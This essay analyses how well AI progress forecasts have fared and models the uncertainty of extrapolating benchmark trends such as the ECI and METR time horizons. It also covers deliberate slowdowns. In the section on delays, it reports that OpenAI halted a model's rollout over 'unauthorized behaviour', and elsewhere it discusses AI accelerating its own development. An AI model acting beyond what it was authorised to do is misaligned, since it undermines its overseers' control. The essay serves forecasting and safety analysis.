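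The programming result alone is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had together solved three. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. A lucky result is more likely when several companies are competing for the top score. But the institute's conclusion also rests on the tournament, where the misses were all in the same direction.

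### Close forecasts and early ones

Forecasters predicted some 2025 benchmark scores well. In a survey run by the website AI Digest, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the best AI score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median was also nearly right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

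The same forecaster can be too high on one forecast and too low on another. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She made new forecasts in January 2026, and by early March her forecast for METR's time horizon already looked too low, as she recounts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Lowering that forecast to correct for her 2025 benchmark errors would have made it worse.

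Some public predictions for 2025 were much too fast. *2025 in AI predictions* lists three:

- Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human.
- Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics.
- The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have a system able to prove theorems as well as he could.

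AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses. In one miss, Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, predicted in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. In another, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so Amodei's prediction was early even for his own company, though not absurd.

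The website deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five is a poor guide to how careful forecasters do. But careful forecasters have not always underestimated progress. A July 2021 review of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred (cited in Open Philanthropy, 2023).

Forecasters have also misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. In 2025, Robert de Neufville thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test.

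### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small group, the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the scenario's writers says the dates were close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. A scenario has to follow a single path, so comparing it with events can show whether they are ahead of or behind that path, but not whether the writers' probabilities were good.

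The group graded its own predictions for 2025 by dividing the actual pace of each measure by the predicted pace. A result of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
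| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A path from the group's own model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The overall figure depends on how the group combines the measures. Averaging over categories gives 58–66%, but the individual predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The group prefers the lower figures because it is less sure about how capable AI will become with a given amount of computing power than about how fast computing power will grow. The time-horizon result has a second value, 0.66, measured against a graph that the group first published with an error.

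One of the worst grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, so the low grade is not mainly a sign of slow growth since then.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events of its decisive year, 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication and the end was 33 months after, and dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months. In July 2026 the group revised the pace to "more like 75%", which by the same arithmetic gives August 2027 to the end of 2028.

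Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that if METR is right, AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, which is five months ahead of the scenario. The figure covers only AI's contribution to research, so it doesn't replace the 75%, which averages many measures.

The result surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even using the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

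A surprise of this size could mean that the model was wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. Suppose METR was five times as likely to report the speed-up if it was real as if it wasn't. Someone who fully trusted the August model should then have raised the 4% only to about 17%. Lifland and colleagues went much further because they also stopped trusting the model, and now discuss several ways it may have been wrong.

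Their forecasts have changed direction more than once. They moved later during 2025, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to replace a company's human researchers, would exist before 2029. In November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance at somewhat under 50%.

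### Why forecasts miss

Some forecasters misjudge a trend that is already visible. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These forecasts imply a doubling time of seven months during 2026 and roughly three years after that. Medians for separate dates needn't form one consistent path, but nothing in the record at that time pointed to such a slowdown. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

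In other cases the trend changes. Before Minerva, MATH scores had hardly risen, and the test's creators had written that larger models alone would not be enough to make much progress. A forecaster who correctly extended the earlier trend would still have been wrong by more than 40 points. Forecasters can allow for this by giving a wider range of outcomes, particularly for a new test that few teams have tried.

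Benchmark scores can also improve without a matching improvement in the ability they are meant to measure. AI programs matched specialists on sets of medical images, but radiologists also choose tests, talk to other doctors and handle unusual cases, so the scores were a poor guide to whether AI could replace them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the tasks in the original *AI 2027* forecast are over 100 times as long as those OpenAI's agents complete reliably in real work.

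Forecasts can also be too high. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly in 2025 than both *AI 2027* and the survey predicted. The benchmark's faulty checks may explain part of the gap. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found faulty checks in at least 59% of them.

### Dates for human-level AI

It is too early to grade forecasts of human-level AI, but repeated surveys show how they have changed. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023. Each survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out before the next survey, in 2023, when the median date was 2047.

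The same surveys asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the median answers were 2138, 2164 and 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 medians for the two questions are 69 years apart, so the wording clearly changes what people imagine.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter definition of AGI than most. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens.

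The experts' date of 2050 is the halfway point only if AGI arrives this century, and they gave that an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only 40%. On the same condition, they gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. Interpolating between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
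| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | A general AI passes harder tests, one of them physical | February 2033 |
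| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 |

Metaculus's two dates differ by more than four years, although many of the same people probably answered both questions. The weaker version requires, among other things, a good score on a school-leaving exam and progress in an old video game. The stronger one also requires the system to assemble a model car, so it depends on robotics, where progress has been slower.

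Metaculus's median date for the stronger question has moved later while benchmark scores have risen. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave it as about 2031 at the end of 2024. It was October 2032 in July 2026, and February 2033 by 4 September, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. The median was six or seven years away on both the first and last of these dates, so the change need not mean that forecasters thought progress had slowed. If forecasters think an event has the same chance of happening every year, their median moves a year later with each year that passes without it.

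Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are also hard to infer from forecasts of benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that people who expect AGI late don't necessarily expect low scores in the next year. They may think the benchmarks leave out something important, so high scores alone won't change their minds.

The AI Impacts survey of 2016 also covered individual tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The median respondent expected AI to fold laundry as well as a shop employee in about six years, and to equal the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest in about 34 years, or around 2050. The laundry forecast was too early, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' low rating for such robots in 2022 shows. The Putnam forecast was too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best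 human score was 90. Respondents had the order of the two tasks wrong, so moving all their forecasts earlier or all of them later would not have corrected both.

### What researchers say about the pace

Surveys rarely include a direct question about the pace of progress, but the 2016 survey did. In it, 67% of respondents said that progress in machine learning had been faster in the second half of their career, while 10% said the first half. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. The responses fit the records in speech and image recognition, but they cover a short period in which the field was also growing quickly. People may also remember recent advances better, and the question didn't specify a scale for measuring progress.

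Respondents in all three surveys also assessed the feedback argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In each survey, about half gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly right. Their views on it barely changed across the surveys, while their median date for human-level AI moved more than a decade earlier.

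The institute also asks its panel whether the world in 2030 will best match a scenario of slow, moderate or rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, leaving no suitable answer for anyone who expects less. The objection goes too far, since the factory robots in that scenario can do only repetitive tasks that need little adaptability. But respondents who choose "slow" may still expect large advances, so the share who choose it can't be read as the share who expect progress to slow down.

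## How far a trend can be extended

Many of the forecasts that missed gave a single date or score, with no tested estimate of how wrong it might be. Researchers studying other technologies have measured how fast errors grow when someone extends a trend. Their results show how much a forecaster can learn from a record as short as AI's.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of products ranging from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. They started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In their model, every technology's cost changes by a typical percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock:

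log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and K is the typical size of a shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

After an unusually good year, a trend line forecast returns to the line, whereas a random walk forecast starts from the latest value because the gain is assumed to be permanent. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when the old trend line predicted 168. With growth of 14 points a year, the forecast for a year later is 182 using the trend line and 188 using the random walk.

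Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short periods. But an AI model's score also contains measurement error that doesn't carry over to the next model, and Epoch AI's revision of the scale probably explains a point or two of Fable 5.2's lead. So a sensible starting point is between the two.

A forecast from this model can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and the drift estimated from past data may be too high or too low. For a forecast h years ahead, based on a record of m yearly changes, the two combine into

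typical error = K × √(h + h² ÷ m)

The first term under the root comes from new shocks and the second from error in estimating the drift. With a three-year record, the terms sum to 1.33 one year ahead and 3.33 two years ahead, so the typical error is 1.15 times K and 1.8 times K, respectively.

| Length of record | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.15 K | 1.8 K | 3.7 K | 6.6 K |
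| 6 years | 1.08 K | 1.6 K | 3.0 K | 5.2 K |
| 16 years | 1.03 K | 1.5 K | 2.6 K | 4.0 K |

Data covering more years helps a lot with a forecast for ten years ahead but only a little with next year's. Adding data points within the same years hardly helps, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values. For example, thirteen record-setting models from a period of less than two years are little more useful for estimating drift than the first and last of them alone.

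The table applies to a forecaster who knows K. Someone who has to estimate K from the same three yearly changes could easily get a value far too small, so to cover 90% of outcomes, their range must extend 2.9 typical errors in each direction instead of 1.6.

### Tests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts. For every possible date in each record, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies.

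The errors grew with the forecast period much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to resemble the previous year's. Typical errors were therefore about 1.4 times as large as predicted, which would raise the figures for a three-year record to about 1.6 K and 2.6 K. Once they allowed for related shocks, the model matched the whole spread of errors well. They then estimated a probability of about 5% that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

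These tests probably make forecasting look somewhat easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster decades ago could not have known which technologies to leave out.

Rapid progress also tends to be less predictable. The price of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year, and shocks to it were about the same size. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by 57% in a typical year, but a typical shock multiplied or divided the cost by 2.3. The time horizons of AI models have grown faster than any cost in the study fell, so forecasters have little reason to expect small shocks to them.

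Forecasters can also track inputs instead of dates. Wright's law, an older rule, relates a product's cost to the total number of units ever made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found it only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on dates. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts missed in the same direction by similar amounts. This is expected when production grows steadily, since each year then adds about the same percentage to the total. Similarly, AI forecasts based on training compute should be close to those based on dates unless the growth rate of compute changes.

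### The ECI as a three-year record

The record ECI score was about 126 in September 2023, 137 a year later, 150 in September 2025 and 167 in September 2026. The yearly gains were therefore about 11, 13 and 17 points, with an average of 14 and a typical shock of about 3. (The index already behaves like a logarithm, so the model applies to its points directly.)

The formula gives a typical error of about 4 points for a forecast of next year's record and about 6 for a two-year forecast. If the shocks really are this size, 90% of outcomes one year ahead should fall within 6 points of the forecast. If three gains are the only evidence of their size, the range has to be 11 points each way. Scores from the months in between add some evidence, so the right width is probably between the two, but the wider range is safer.

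The gains also rose each year. Three random numbers come in increasing order one time in six, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that progress is speeding up. But if progress is speeding up, the model's main assumption is wrong.

### When the slope changes

The formula assumes that the drift never changes, so its second term covers only the error in estimating that drift from a short record. If the yearly gain later doubled from 14 to 28 points, a forecast would be 14 points too low after one year and 28 after two, far more than the typical errors of 4 and 6.

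A past change in slope causes a different problem, because it makes older data misleading. Suppose a forecaster has six yearly gains with shocks of 3 points, and suspects that the underlying gain rose from 8 to 14 points halfway through. The table shows the typical error of a forecast two years ahead.

| Data used | If the slope never changed | If it changed halfway |
|---|---|---|
| All six years | 4.9 points | 7.7 points |
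| Last three years | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |

Dropping the older half of the record raises the forecast error by 0.6 points if the trend did not change and lowers it by more than 2 points if it did. Judged by average squared error, the shorter record is better if the probability of a change is more than one in six. The statistical evidence for a change in 2024 puts the probability well above that.

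Farmer and Lafond came to the opposite conclusion for their technologies. Their forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record to 16 years, so they recommend using as much data as possible. Some of the trends changed slope, but these breaks were too small or too rare to spoil the forecasts. The measured errors include the effect of these breaks, so the error rates allow for an ordinary number of them. But the error rates are no guide to how likely AI is to speed up its own development, since no technology in the sample could do that.

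Hindcasts of AI progress cover much shorter periods. Epoch AI compared its eight curves only on predictions up to 12 months ahead. Nobody has yet tested a method of forecasting general AI capability over five years, because the scales for measuring it are too new.

### Extending the two AI trends

In March 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The table projects this figure forward using the three doubling times that METR measured from different starting years.

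| Doubling time | Trend since | March 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 | 58 hours | 210 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 | 110 hours | 760 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 | 275 hours | 4,700 hours |

The forecasts for March 2027 range from a week and a half to almost seven weeks, counting 40 hours as a week. Those for March 2028 range from about five weeks to more than two working years. The choice of starting year changes the forecast almost fivefold after one year and 22-fold after two.

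The starting value matters less. Sixteen hours is only a lower bound. If the true figure was 32 hours, every number in the table would double, and AI would reach each length one doubling time sooner, or three to six and a half months. Nobody could check even the lowest forecast with METR's present tasks.

On the ECI, a gain of 15 points a year would take the record from Fable 5.2's 174 in November 2026 to 189 a year later, and double that rate would take it to 204. The 204 figure is only an illustration, because METR measured the doubling at one company and on a different index. The steady forecast has a range of 11 points each way, from 178 to 200, so a year at the doubled rate should be enough to distinguish it from the steady rate.

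### Slowdown, constant pace or acceleration

Progress could slow because growth in compute falters or because companies run out of cheap ways to expand reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because of the limits on reinforcement learning. The ECI showed no sign of slowing up to November 2026, but the limits on compute remain. If the yearly gain fell back to the 8 points measured before 2024, the record score would reach about 182 in November 2027.

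Progress can keep a constant pace even if each advance is harder than the last, as long as larger budgets and better AI tools make up the difference, as seems to have happened for two years. Released models support this case best. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who is convinced that progress is accelerating, grants that those models alone could fit a single step up with an otherwise unchanged rate.

Progress will accelerate only if AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down, and keeps doing so, either at several companies or at one that stays ahead. METR's assessment is the main evidence that acceleration has begun. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged its estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also reads the assessment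 as a sign that development could "by default, accelerate further".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable", but says it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

A forecaster who can't choose between the three cases can give each a weight. Suppose the weights are 20% for a slowdown (a forecast of 182), 50% for a constant pace (189) and 30% for a doubled rate (204). The average forecast for November 2027 is then 192, with a typical error of about 9 points, compared with 4 from random shocks alone. Almost any weights that give all three cases a serious chance would produce a similar result. Over a year or more, uncertainty about the slope adds more error than random shocks do.

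### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also choose to change the pace, which violates another assumption of the random walk, that shocks are unrelated to how far the technology has come. AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026 because their models had become capable enough to cause serious incidents. If dangerous progress makes a delay more likely, very high forecasts are somewhat less likely to come true than simply extending the trend implies.

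The effect of a delay on a trend depends on whether a company delays releasing a model or training it. A delayed release changes only the public record. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's unauthorized behaviour. By November Epoch AI was already testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's pauses in training over the summer could slow development itself, but GPT-6 Astra still set an ECI record in September that was slightly above the trend line.

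Delaying a single training run shifts the trend by a fixed time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would begin pre-training its next generation of models in January 2027 instead of November 2026. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that Anthropic may extend it, and that smaller-scale research will continue. The company wants the time to improve its models' security and alignment (how reliably they act as intended).

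At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points on the ECI, too little to distinguish from ordinary scatter. On METR's scale, which doubles every 131 days, it is about a third of a doubling. The actual loss is probably smaller, because researchers can use the extra weeks to find better methods for the delayed run. The effect should also appear late, since a model that starts training in January 2027 won't reach the public for months. The delay justifies moving the expected date of Anthropic's next generation back by six weeks, but not a change to the slope.

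A delay that recurs with every generation of models changes the slope of the trend. Exame reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on the capabilities of later models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that legislation require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did, and that the next generation would take 120 days without a wait. During the wait, researchers work at two-thirds of the new speed, so they lose a third of that time:

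| Wait before using the new model | Time for the next generation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | |
| 14 days | 125 days | 4% |
| 60 days | 140 days | 17% |
| 90 days | 150 days | 25% |

Anthropic's own experiment would therefore hardly be visible on any graph. The longest wait would matter more, particularly if every company had to observe it, but in this example it would still only slow progress from 14 points a year to about 11. Waiting limits progress most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is also when an acceleration would be most dangerous.

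Longer delays are possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes laws that would govern the pace of frontier AI development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

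Forecasters should not treat a proposal to slow AI development as an actual slowdown. METR was still collecting the data that led it to report a doubled pace at Anthropic when Amodei published his first essay. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. If one company slows down alone, a rival may set the next record. A binding rule for all companies, or repeated delays in starting training at several of them, would be a much better reason to lower the slope of a forecast.

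### Making a forecast

A forecaster who has to give one number for the time horizon in March 2027 could average the three trends, which imply 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. The average of 2.9 gives about 120 hours. The slowest trend alone gives 58 hours and the fastest gives 275, so the forecast depends heavily on the starting year. Equal weights are a reasonable default for a forecaster with no strong view about which period the next one will resemble. They also prevent the forecaster from choosing the start date that gives the answer they want.

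Several scales are better than one only if they measure different things. The three scales that sped up in Epoch AI's comparison are all weighted towards mathematics and programming, so they are not independent evidence of acceleration. A forecast about office work or laboratory research needs evidence from that kind of work.

Even a good ECI forecast can leave the score on a particular test very uncertain. If the forecast is uncertain by 11 points each way and its middle value implies a score of 50%, the score on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. On WeirdML, whose curve is much flatter, the range is 30% to 70%. A specific ability therefore needs its own forecast, based on how well current models do each step involved.

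Forecasters should also estimate delays separately, by first forecasting the score if companies keep to their plans and then estimating how likely a long delay is. At 15 points a year, even a three-month halt across the whole industry would lower the record by less than 4 points, which is much smaller than the difference between a steady and a doubled rate. But three months may matter a great deal to someone who needs to know when a model will cross a dangerous threshold.

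Forecasters should write down in advance what would change their minds. If the ECI record keeps rising by 15 points a year, it should be about 181 or 182 in early May 2027, six months after Fable 5.2, with a 90% range from roughly 174 to 189. A record above 189 by then would be good evidence that the pace had risen, and six months without any new record would be good evidence of a slowdown. They should also specify which version of the index they are using, since another revision could move the scores, and decide how to count a model that a company has finished but not released.
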